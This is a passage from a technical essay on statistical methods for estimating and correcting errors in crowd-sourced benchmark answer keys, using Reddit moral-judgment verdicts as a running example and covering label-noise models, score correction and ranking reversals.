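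Another problem is that the Dawid–Skene model puts every post into one of a few classes, while blame comes in degrees. Suppose half of the at-fault posts are blatant and get 95% "at fault" votes, and the other half are borderline and get 60%. Even if every commenter judges alone, votes on the same at-fault post will have a correlation of about 0.18, because blatant posts get a higher share of "at fault" votes than borderline ones.

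Ahn studied this problem for ratings of quality. The AGORA model places each item on a continuous scale and estimates how strongly each judge's ratings respond to quality. Ahn proves that if quality is continuous, AGORA approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of items grows. The Dawid–Skene model can stay below that level however many items there are, because it assumes that each item belongs to a discrete category. This can happen even when there are only two verdicts.

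The proof doesn't establish how large the shortfall is, and in practice it may be small. On samples of 50 items from three benchmarks, AGORA's correlation with human ratings was about 0.03 higher than Dawid–Skene's. On the full datasets the difference was only 0.001 to 0.012, so most of AGORA's advantage seems to have come from needing less data.

AGORA still assumes that judges are independent once quality is fixed. Ahn checked groups of judges containing two models from the same family, and AGORA beat the plain average in 96% of them. But shared errors affect the plain average too, so this doesn't show that AGORA handles shared errors well. Ahn also warns that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share.

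### Modelling the dependence

An evaluator can also try to model the dependence directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which come from physics and add a number for each pair of judges to describe how strongly they tend to vote together. The simpler version uses the same numbers whatever the true answer is, and the fuller version has a separate set for each answer. They tested both on six language models, without using the correct answers in fitting:

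| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simpler Ising model | Fuller Ising model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These large gains would be hard to repeat on a forum. Six judges form 15 pairs, and each judge can label every item. The 104,000 commenters in the data that Plepi and colleagues used form 5.4 billion pairs, and nearly all of these pairs share too few threads to compare. Small panels have a different problem. With three judges, the Dawid–Skene model already has as many unknowns as the votes have free frequencies, so none are left to estimate dependence between judges.

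When the correlations between judges look widespread, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with a hidden factor that affects all the judges. On a forum, this factor could represent the influence of an early top comment. It needs far fewer parameters, but it could be hard to separate from the truth, since both push all the votes in a thread in the same direction.

More complicated methods also don't always help on new data. Hossain and colleagues used a small set of trusted answers to choose between majority vote and three alternatives, two of which account for shared errors. Using this procedure, they chose majority vote on all eight new datasets about factual accuracy.

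### Estimating the culture's own key

If a benchmark builder wants to capture the community's own view, shared customs are not errors. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes an anthropological method for learning what a culture holds to be true when the researcher knows neither the answers nor which informants are knowledgeable.

Their model gives each informant a competence D, the probability of knowing the culture's answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know it guesses among L options, so the probability of a correct answer is

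D + (1 − D)/L

With a competence of 0.7 and five options, this is 76%. Two informants give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise match by luck one time in L. With two options, their agreement rate therefore satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = D₁ × D₂

This is the equation that gave the accuracies of three judges in the simple Dawid–Skene case, with D in place of 2a − 1. Here, though, "correct" explicitly means correct according to the culture, so the 125 posts in the invented forum on which the public disagrees would not count as errors.

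The method assumes that all informants share one culture, that they answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Romney and colleagues say it does not apply if some informants' answers are negatively correlated beyond what chance would produce. On a forum, such correlations could mean that there are two camps and no single community view to estimate.

The main obstacle on Reddit is getting independent answers, which anthropologists can get by interviewing people separately. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which informants walked through gardens and named the varieties of manioc growing there. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when asked again, which suggests that agreement reflected knowledge. A benchmark builder could do something similar by asking a sample of forum members to judge posts privately, then again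 a few weeks later. A small sample may be enough, since Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar domains with as few as four informants.

### Asking voters to predict the vote

Another method can overrule the majority using a single question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects "the answer that is more popular than people predict", known as the surprisingly popular answer.

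In an invented example, 80% of people vote "at fault" when the poster is at fault, and 60% do when the poster isn't, so the majority verdict is always "at fault". People who know how harsh the crowd tends to be but are unsure about this post will predict a share between 60% and 80%. If they consider both cases equally likely before voting, their average prediction is about 70% in both. A rule that chooses the verdict that is more popular than predicted is then correct in both cases. It chooses "not at fault" when the actual "at fault" share is 60%, and "at fault" when the share is 80%.

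MIT News reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. Researchers can look up the answers to those questions. Prelec and colleagues say the rule also suits one-off questions, such as those about legal disputes or artistic merit, though its accuracy on those is harder to test.

The "surprisingly popular" rule works only if people's predictions take account of the crowd's bias. If everyone on the forum thinks its customs are right, they will predict about 80% support for the forum's view and get about 80%, so no answer will be surprisingly popular. The rule can also favour a minority's answer merely because its members know they are outnumbered. A small group with unusual views about tipping may predict everyone else's verdict accurately while the majority overlooks the group. The group's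 answer would then be surprisingly popular whether or not it matched the target.

Reddit doesn't collect predictions of how others will vote, and people who have seen the votes would mostly repeat what they saw. A benchmark builder would have to ask for predictions from people who had read the post but not the thread.

### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can test a fitted model by simulating votes from it and comparing them with the real ones. If real threads are lopsided or closely split much more often than simulated ones, the model leaves out something that affects the votes. In Kohli's data, all nine judge models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

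Simulation can also show how much a particular violation of the model's assumptions would distort its estimate of the answer key's error rate. The evaluator generates votes with a known truth and a known amount of copying, fits the model, and compares the estimated error rate with the actual one. In the example where C always copies A, the estimate would be 0% and the actual rate 16%.

Another check is to fit the model to half the commenters in each thread and predict how the other half voted. In the thread that split 210 to 190, the model with interchangeable voters would predict about 80% "at fault" votes from the held-out group, but the real figure would probably be near 52%. Good predictions wouldn't prove that commenters voted independently, because those who read the same top comment may all have shifted the same way. People who judged the post without seeing the thread would make a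 better test group.

The evaluator can also look for residual correlation, meaning correlation that remains after scoring each vote against the inferred answers. Romney and colleagues note that it should be close to zero if their model is right. To see how much could arise by chance, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty 10,000 times. The correlation averaged 0.06 across the shuffles and never reached the observed value of 0.39.

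Few pairs of commenters have judged enough of the same posts to compare their votes directly, but the spread of vote shares across posts gives a rough estimate of how correlated the votes are. Suppose the posts that the model labels "at fault" have 50 votes each and an average of 80% "at fault" votes. If the votes were independent, the share would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points across posts. If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, the variance is 4.5 times what independence would produce. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies the variance by 1 + 49ρ, so ρ is about 0.07, and the 50 votes carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. This correlation includes the effects of difficulty and degrees of blame as well as copying.

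A low residual correlation can be misleading because the model infers the answers that best explain the votes. When C always copies A, the model estimates that both are perfectly accurate, so they have no residual errors to correlate. With only three judges, the model can usually fit the votes exactly even when its assumptions are wrong. Four judges give 15 free frequencies for 9 unknowns, so the fit provides some test of those assumptions.

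None of these checks would find a problem in the invented forum, whose customs differ from the public's on 125 posts. Finding those errors takes judgments from outside the forum, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes. The set can be imperfect and still measure shared mistakes. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the trusted answers raised their estimate of the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. In the invented forum, the model would predict almost no errors in a random sample of 200 keys, while an accurate panel drawn from the wider public would reject about 25.

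## How errors in the key change a model's score

When an answer key contains errors, a model can give the right answer and lose the mark, or make the same mistake as the key and gain one. With two possible answers, the model scores a point exactly when it and the key are both right or both wrong. Let A be the model's true accuracy, meaning how often it matches the target judgment, and let e be the key error rate. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, then

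observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

The first term covers posts where the model and the key are both right, and the second covers posts where both are wrong. In the invented benchmark, the key's error rate e is 12.5%, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125, or 80%.

Collecting the terms in A gives e + (1 − 2e)A. In this example, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.75 points to the score. A model that guesses at random scores 50% whatever the key error rate, and a model that does worse than chance scores above its true accuracy.

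### The noise ceiling

A perfect model (A = 1) scores 1 − e, which is 87.5% in the invented benchmark. This is the noise ceiling caused by errors in the key.

After relabelling the Tamil phone calls, Santhoshkumar estimated a ceiling of 97.1%, the score a model would get if it labelled every test clip correctly. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the clips, and about 99.3% of those labels were right. On the disputed clips, 93.5% were right. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors probably didn't limit it. The ceiling is rough because it relies on a single listener.

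Label errors matter more as models improve. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. That is a small problem for a model that gets 30% of items wrong, but a large one for a model that gets 3% wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measured the effect on the task of identifying which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. It scored the same predictions on 4,861 items against successively better keys, and language models' scores rose by between 6.5 and 10.2 points. The paper warns that above 90% accuracy, the remaining label errors are about as common as the model's own.

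A model can still score above the ceiling if it shares the key's mistakes. Suppose a model scores 95% on the invented benchmark. It can get at most 87.5 points from posts where the key is right, so it must have repeated at least 75 of the key's 125 errors. Those answers are wrong, so its true accuracy is at most 92.5%. A model that had learned the forum's habits from Reddit could repeat that many errors quite easily.

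### When one kind of entry is less reliable

The simple formula assumes that the key is equally reliable for both true answers, but in the invented benchmark it is much better at recognising posters who are at fault. Suppose a model wrongly excuses 20% of the posters who are truly at fault and rightly clears 90% of the others, whatever the key's answer. These are its expected results:

| Invented figures | Posts | Model matches the key | Model matches the target |
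| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key at fault, target at fault | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Key at fault, target not at fault | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Key not at fault, target at fault | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Key not at fault, target not at fault | 475 | 427.5 | 427.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 762.5 | 857.5 |

The model's true accuracy is 85.75%, but it scores 76.25%. The simple formula predicts 76.8%, so the imbalance hardly affects measured overall accuracy.

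It matters a great deal for the posts keyed "at fault". The model excuses 80 of the 400 posters who are truly at fault and 90 of the 100 who aren't, so it appears to excuse 170 of 500, or 34%, when the true rate is 20%. In general,

observed excusing rate = (1 − r)f + rg

where r is the share of "at fault" entries that are wrong, f is the rate at which the model excuses posters who are truly at fault, and g is the rate at which it clears posters who are not. Even a perfect model would appear to excuse 20% of posters here.

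Cheng, Yu and colleagues' sycophancy benchmark used only posts of this kind, and its eight models excused 42% of posters on average. Nobody has measured r for that key. If r were 20% and the models excused 90% of the wrongly blamed posters, the rate at which they excused posters who were actually at fault would be (0.42 − 0.18)/0.8, or 30%. If r were 5%, that rate would be about 39%. Errors in the key could therefore inflate the benchmark's result considerably, but only a very inaccurate key could account for all of it.

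With more than two options, a model and a key that are both wrong may give different answers. If wrong answers are spread evenly over k options, the two agree one time in k − 1, and the second term of the simple formula becomes (1 − A)e/(k − 1). With four options, the invented model's predicted score would fall from 76.8% to 75.6%. If most wrong answers go to one tempting option, the score will be closer to the two-option figure. In either case, a perfect model's score is still capped at 1 − e.

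### Correcting the score by inversion

An evaluator who knows e can run the simple formula backwards:

A = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the invented model this gives (0.7625 − 0.125)/0.75, or 85%, close to the true 85.75%. This is the same correction that allowed for a fallible panel in the audit. Its general version, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, is

A = (observed accuracy − α) / (s − α)

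where s is the chance that the key gives a mark to a truly right answer and α the chance that it gives one to a truly wrong answer. In the table, the key gives marks to 747.5 of the model's 857.5 right answers (87.2%) and to 15 of its 142.5 wrong ones (10.5%). Putting these into the formula gives exactly 85.75%.

Choi and colleagues show that the formula also works when fallible people mark the model's answers. If a reference panel were wrong on a random 5% of posts, the invented model would match it 82.2% of the time. Setting s to 95% and α to 5% then recovers 85.75%.

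The rates s and α depend on the model as well as the key, because they depend on which posts the model gets right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind when language models marked other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the gap s − α for one judge was 0.38 when it marked one model and 0.09 when it marked another. An evaluator who applies one model's s and α to another model may therefore introduce a new error. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression that can test for such differences.

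For a yes/no key, the evaluator can avoid this by working with the error rates of the entries. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of "at fault" and "not at fault" entries that are wrong. If the model clears a share u of posters keyed "at fault" and v of those keyed "not at fault", then

true excusing rate = [(1 − r₀)u − r₁v] / (1 − r₁ − r₀)

With r₁ = 20%, r₀ = 5%, u = 34% and v = 86.5%, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. The same r₁ and r₀ can be used for any model whose mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key. A benchmark with only "at fault" posts has no v, so its builders would need some "not at fault" posts to make the correction.

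### When the key is too weak to invert

Inversion divides by 1 − 2e or s − α, which magnifies every error in the inputs when that divisor is small. The uncertainty is considerable even for the invented benchmark, which has a moderately good key. Its key error rate is between 8% and 17% according to the audit, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 81% to 90%.

The correction becomes nearly useless when the key has more errors. If 40% of the entries were wrong at random, the invented model would score 57.2%. An evaluator who overestimated the key's error rate by three points, at 43%, would calculate a true accuracy of 101%, while one who underestimated it by three points would calculate 78%.

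*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) measures this loss as the number of noisy items that give as much information as one perfectly labelled item, assuming a known error rate and independent errors. For the invented model, the simple formula gives about 2.6 noisy posts per perfectly labelled post when 12.5% of the key is wrong, and about 50 when 40% is wrong.

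On a small benchmark, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one. With 50 posts and a key that is 40% wrong, the invented model's raw score would typically be off by 29 points and its corrected score by 35. Fiedler cites earlier work in epidemiology that found the same problem, and advises checking s − α before trusting a correction. In the biology example, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.09 ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the evaluator would be dividing by a number that could be zero.

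Some researchers replace an impossible corrected result with the nearest possible value. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it wrongly judged 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs in a test set to be similar. If the model found fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar in the full data, the corrected rate would be negative, so the researchers set it to zero. This is reasonable for such a small correction, but an evaluator who gets a corrected accuracy of 101% should suspect the error rates or the assumption of independence before reporting 100%.

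### A bound that needs no independence

When the key is right about a post, the model's answer is scored correctly. Observed and true accuracy can therefore differ only because of posts where the key is wrong, so they differ by at most e, the share of such posts. The invented model's true accuracy must lie between 63.75% and 88.75%, regardless of how its mistakes relate to the key's.

With two possible answers there is also an exact formula. If b is the share of posts where the model and the key are both wrong, then

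A = observed accuracy + e − 2b

The invented model shares 15 mistakes with the key, so b, the share of posts that both get wrong, is 1.5%, and the model's true accuracy A is 76.25 + 12.5 − 3, or 85.75%. The simple inversion formula estimates b by assuming that the model's mistakes are independent of the key's. This estimate is least accurate for a model that copies the key on every post. Such a model scores 100%, shares all 125 mistakes and has a true accuracy of 87.5%, but the formula gives 117%.

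Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that models excused 42% of 2,000 posters whom the key labeled "at fault". If a fifth of those labels were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 27.5% to 52.5%. It would be 27.5% if the models had excused all 400 wrongly blamed posters, because only 440 of the other 1,600 would then have been excused. It would be 52.5% if they had excused none of the 400, because all 840 excused posters would then be among the 1,600.

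The bound is too wide to be much use for a very good model. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives the example of an email filter that is wrong 0.5% of the time. If users mislabel 6% of messages, the filter's measured error rate will be between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of the filter's errors fall on mislabeled messages, and nearly all of that measured error will come from the labels.

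### Auditing the score itself

An evaluator with a reference panel can measure the effect of shared mistakes directly. The panel judges a random sample of posts, and the evaluator compares the model's marks from the key with its marks from the panel:

corrected score = score on the unaudited posts − average of (mark from key − mark from panel) on the audited posts

Suppose the panel judges 200 posts drawn at random from the invented benchmark and makes no mistakes. It should find about 25 wrong entries in the key. The model is right on about 22 of these, which are wrongly marked as incorrect, and wrong on about 3, which are wrongly marked as correct. The errors therefore lower the model's score by a net 19 marks in 200, or 9.5 percentage points, and the corrected score is 76.25 + 9.5, or 85.75%.

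The method works just as well for the model that copies the key, because it doesn't require the model's mistakes to be independent of the key's. The panel finds about 25 posts where the model and the key are both wrong, so the evaluator subtracts 12.5 points from the model's score of 100% and gets the correct 87.5%.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities, for scientists who have many machine-made predictions and a few trusted measurements. For a benchmark, the marks from the key play the part of the predictions. The 95% interval is

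±1.96 × √(σ²_d/n + σ²_m/N)

where n is the number of audited posts, N the number of unaudited ones, σ²_d the variance of the difference between the two marks, and σ²_m the variance of the marks from the key. The first term usually dominates because n is small, so the interval is narrow when the key and the panel usually agree.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that poor predictions make the interval wider but do not make it wrong, as long as nobody used the audited data to produce the predictions. A builder breaks this condition by correcting the 25 wrong entries and then comparing the repaired key with the same panel verdicts. The builder will find no errors, even though about 100 remain in the other 800 posts.

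### How wide the intervals are

The evaluator could also ignore the key and report the model's accuracy on the 200 audited posts. *PPI++* (2023) warns that plain prediction-powered inference can do worse than this when the predictions are poor. It introduces a version that decides how far to trust them:

corrected score = panel score on audited posts + λ × (key score on unaudited posts − key score on audited posts)

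Setting λ to 0 uses only the audit, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of marks agree, and for the invented model it is about 0.41. Treating the 1,000 posts as a sample from a larger population, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Method (invented figures, 200 audited posts) | Interval |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 points |
| Panel's verdicts only | ±4.8 points |
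| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |
| Inversion, with s and α estimated from the audit | ±7.1 points |

The key adds surprisingly little here. The best method is equivalent to having the panel judge about 90 more posts and ignoring the key.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples and a judge that is better than chance, plain prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as inversion. In their simulations, inversion did worst with weak judges. When a judge was right 60% of the time, inversion's confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

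They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Two language models judged the same answers, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to correct the judges' estimates of how often Claude Opus 4 won. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals from inversion were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, and those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using judges this weak seems to have gained nothing. According to the abstract of *PPI++*, its intervals "always improve" on those from the trusted labels alone. But with so few labels the estimate of λ is itself unreliable, a problem that Choi and colleagues also mention.

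Fiedler notes that PPI++ generally needs new human labels for every model, which is expensive when people have to grade each model's written answers. A benchmark with fixed verdicts avoids most of this cost because the panel judges the posts rather than the models' answers. The same 200 verdicts can therefore correct the score of any model that answers those posts, including models released years later. The panel's mistakes still affect the corrected score.

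### What label-noise theory proves about scores

Computer scientists have studied wrong labels mostly as a problem for training. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyses class-conditional noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. In the invented key, that chance is 5.9% for posts whose writer is truly at fault and 17.4% for the others.

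One of their results also applies to evaluation. They show how to replace the usual penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer with penalties that are correct on average, even though the evaluator sees only the noisy labels. If ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the two error rates, a model that agrees with an "at fault" entry gets −ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀), and one that disagrees gets (1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀). For "not at fault" entries, ρ₁ and ρ₀ change places. The penalties for the invented key are:

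| Invented figures | Model agrees with the key | Model disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key: at fault | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| Key: not at fault | −0.23 | 1.23 |

The invented model's penalties add up to 142.5 over the 1,000 posts, which equals its true error rate of 14.25%. The penalty on any single post means little, since nobody knows whether that entry in the key is wrong. The result holds for any model whose answers don't depend on the noisy labels in the test, provided that key errors occur at random among posts with the same true answer. On a forum, key errors may cluster in posts about tipping or in-laws, and if the model makes the same mistakes there, these penalties will fail just as inversion does.

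Much of the rest of the theory is about how to train a good model on bad labels, and its optimistic results do not apply to scoring. *Label Noise* (2024) argues that developers can often ignore the noise and train as usual. Random errors tend to cancel out in training because a model learns from the pattern across many examples, so it can end up more accurate than its labels. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with 40% of the labels corrupted were more than 88% accurate when tested against clean labels. If 40% of the test labels had also been wrong at random, a model with 88% accuracy would have scored about 58%. A larger test set would have made that score more precise but would not have corrected it.

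*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) found that studies of training with noisy labels generally kept a set of correct labels for testing, and that very few papers dealt with noisy labels in the test itself. Su compares the problem to grading a quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants with poor handwriting, where the student's answers also help to show which answers are right. Su's method combines the labels with the model's answers to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then estimates the model's score without settling on a corrected key. But it assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelers'. If the model and the labelers both learned from Reddit, their agreement would make a shared mistake look like a right answer.

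## When errors in the key change the ranking of models

People often use a benchmark to choose between models, and for that only the order of the scores matters. A key with errors can lower every model's score and still put the models in the right order. If the models' mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, each expected score is e + (1 − 2e)A, so the expected gap between two models is

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

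The gap shrinks but keeps its sign as long as the key error rate e is below 50%. In the invented benchmark, e is 12.5%, so a true gap of 4 points becomes 3. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same formula for any two models that choose between two answers.

A smaller gap is harder to detect. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of posts. Errors in the key shrink the gap between their scores but don't change how often they disagree, so the random variation in the gap stays about the same. For a true gap of 4 points to reach 1.96 standard errors, the evaluator needs about 480 posts with a perfect key and about 850 with the invented one, or about 1.8 times as many (1/0.75²).

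The gap disappears as e approaches 50%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that, in fields such as medicine, an expert may score no better than a random labeller if the answers are uncertain enough.

The formula also assumes that the key is equally reliable for both true answers. The invented key isn't, since it wrongly blames 17% of the posters who are not at fault and wrongly clears only 6% of those who are. That is enough to reverse a close contest between a harsh model and a lenient one, even if neither has learned anything from the key:

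| Invented figures | At-fault posters judged correctly | Other posters judged correctly | True accuracy | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh model | 95% | 80% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| Lenient model | 80% | 93% | 87.5% | 77.4% |

The lenient model is better because it judges posters who are not at fault well, and they make up 575 of the 1,000 posters. But the key has a higher error rate on their posts, which reduces the group's total influence on the score to that of the posters who are at fault. The correction that uses a separate error rate for each kind of entry in the key would restore the right order.

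### One label on many posts

If random error only shrinks the gaps between models' scores, a builder might do better to collect more posts than to clean the labels. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large labelling budget, the best way to find the better of two models is to buy one label for each of many posts rather than several labels for each of a few.

For example, suppose a single vote is right 80% of the time, so a majority of three independent votes is right 89.6% of the time. The majority key keeps 79% of the true gap between two models, and the single-vote key keeps 60%. But the same number of votes covers three times as many posts with single votes, which divides the standard error by 1.73. The gap is therefore about 30% larger with single votes when measured in standard errors.

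Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings for smaller budgets and found no exception. Under their bound, a builder with 1,500 single labels, each 75% likely to be correct, can compare more than 17 models and still have a 95% chance of finding the best one if it leads by ten points.

An audit can still use several judges per post without conflicting with the theorem, because it measures how often the key is wrong, and Dorner and Hardt make an exception for estimating accuracy precisely. Their assumption that every post's label is more likely to be right than wrong is a bigger problem for a community key. That assumption fails on posts where the forum's customs differ from the target public's, and adding more posts of the same kind doesn't help.

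### How the order can reverse

Errors in the key are most harmful when they favour one model over another, which is called differential error. Suppose model A is right on 86% of posts, whether or not the key is right, while model B is right on 89% of posts where the key is right and 33% where it is wrong.

| Invented figures | Posts | A is right | B is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key is right | 875 | 752.5 | 778.75 |
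| Key is wrong | 125 | 107.5 | 41.25 |
| True accuracy | | 86% | 82% |
| Score against the key | | 77% | 86.25% |

Model A is 4 points better than model B but scores 9.25 points lower against the flawed key, because B gets 83.75 marks for repeating the key's mistakes and A gets only 17.5. Collecting more posts with the same kind of key would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

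Dorner and Hardt give a condition that rules this out. The better model leads on average if the key is at least as reliable on posts that only the better model gets right as on posts that only the worse model gets right. If A's and B's mistakes are unrelated within each row of the table, the key is right on 53% of the posts that only A gets right, and on 95% of those that only B gets right. A model trained on part of the test set could break the condition, according to Dorner and Hardt.

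### Why a model might repeat the key's mistakes

A model could also learn a forum's habits from other threads on the same forum. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, compared the verdicts of seven language models with those of r/AmITheAsshole on 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose this period because, as far as they knew, the posts were too recent to be in the models' training data. The models agreed little with each other, but their combined verdicts came close to the Reddit consensus.

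The low agreement suggests that these models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B, were not all simply reproducing the forum's verdicts. The combined result is harder to interpret. Averaging may have cancelled the models' individual tendencies and left those they all learned from older Reddit threads, or the models and the forum may both reflect what most people think. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used no judges from outside the forum, so their comparison can't show whether the models reproduced the forum's mistakes.

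A model could reflect the forum's customs without being trained on its posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite research showing that training data often overrepresents particular demographic groups and cultures. If these are the groups that use Reddit, a model and the forum could make the same mistakes for the same reason. This is plausible, but the research covers training data in general and doesn't measure mistakes on the forum's posts.

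An ordinary audit can show whether a model repeats the key's errors. In a random sample of 200 posts from the invented benchmark, a panel would find about 25 wrong entries. Model A would match three or four of them and model B about 17, although B is wrong on only 11% of the posts where the key is right. A difference that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Third, developers may tune a model on the benchmark itself or on data labelled in the same way. The best evidence for this comes from benchmarks that researchers have corrected.

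### What happened on corrected benchmarks

The best-known study of this kind, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used the predictions of one image classifier, ResNet-50, to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as possibly mislabeled. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged image. They rejected the original label on 2,916 images, and on 1,428 of these a majority agreed on the replacement the method had suggested.

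The researchers rescored 34 classifiers. The corrections left the ranking largely unchanged over the whole test set, but nearly reversed it on the 1,428 corrected images alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Thirteen classifiers tested on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, showed the same pattern.

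With two possible answers, such a reversal would be automatic, because a model that matches a wrong label must itself be wrong. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model can miss both the original label and the corrected one, but it still can't match both when they differ. The larger models matched the wrong labels more often, which is more informative. ResNet-18's rise to first place is weaker evidence that small models are better, because ResNet-50, a closely related model, had suggested the corrected labels and itself rose from 20th to second.

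The stable overall ranking also provides only limited reassurance. The corrected images made up only 2.9% of the test set, and when experts checked images the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 20% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, which implies that most of the errors were still in the key when they compared the rankings.

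"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" also simulates noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the share of originally mislabelled images reached 9%. The paper does not settle why. Large models may have learned label errors from the training data, or developers may have chosen designs that did well on the original test set.

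Corrections have changed rankings more on a recent language benchmark. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 random questions from the development set of BIRD, a popular benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries, and had to correct 48 of them. When 16 systems were run on both versions, their ranks changed by five places on average and by up to nine. CHESS rose from seventh to joint first as its score went from 62% to 81%, while the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score rose slightly, because others gained more.

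The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.32, where 1 means the same order. With only 16 systems, this estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. Errors in the key also explain only part of the change. Jin and colleagues reworded 19 of the questions and corrected the background information for 17, so the systems did not take quite the same test both times. Correcting only the reference queries produced an order that correlated at 0.59 with the order on the fully corrected test. A benchmark builder who corrects verdicts on unchanged Reddit posts might therefore see smaller changes in the ranking.

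Three questions resemble the contest between A and B. On each, CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, lost a mark and CHESS gained one when only the reference query was corrected. On two of them, CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators, who forgot to exclude duplicates from a count. Two questions are too few to show that it learned the mistake from fine-tuning.

The top two systems both lost marks after the corrections. Their developers may have tuned them to the development set, but luck could also explain the drop. The leaders on any noisy test are partly there because its errors happened to favor them, so they tend to fall once the errors are gone.

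Other results are milder. On ImageNet-Hard, for example, Guo found that corrections moved the top ten models by at most two places. The size of the effect seems to depend on the number of errors and whether they favour particular models. Finding this out usually takes human work. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a study of a widely used set of exam questions, found automatic repair difficult even when people had already identified the type of error in each question.

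### Auditing the posts where models disagree

If two models give the same answer to a post, they get the same mark whatever the key's entry is. Only posts on which they disagree can affect the gap between their scores, so an evaluator who just wants to know which model is better can ignore the rest.

This also limits how far the gap can move. With two possible answers, exactly one of two disagreeing models matches the key. If the entry is wrong, correcting it takes a mark from that model and gives one to the other, which changes the gap by two marks. So

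|observed gap − true gap| ≤ 2 × (share of posts where the models disagree and the key is wrong)

The share on the right can't exceed the key error rate, so the gap in the invented benchmark can move by at most 25 points. Errors in the key therefore can't reverse a lead of more than 25 points, however closely the leader's mistakes resemble the key's. Most leads between good models are much smaller, so the evaluator usually has to look at the posts.

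If A's and B's mistakes are unrelated apart from their different relationships to the key, the two models disagree on about 270 of the 1,000 posts. B matches the key on about 181 of these and A on about 89, which gives B its lead of about 92 marks. To reverse the order, a panel would have to reject at least 47 more entries that favour B than entries that favour A. In this example it would reject about 72 that favour B and 6 that favour A, putting A ahead by 40.

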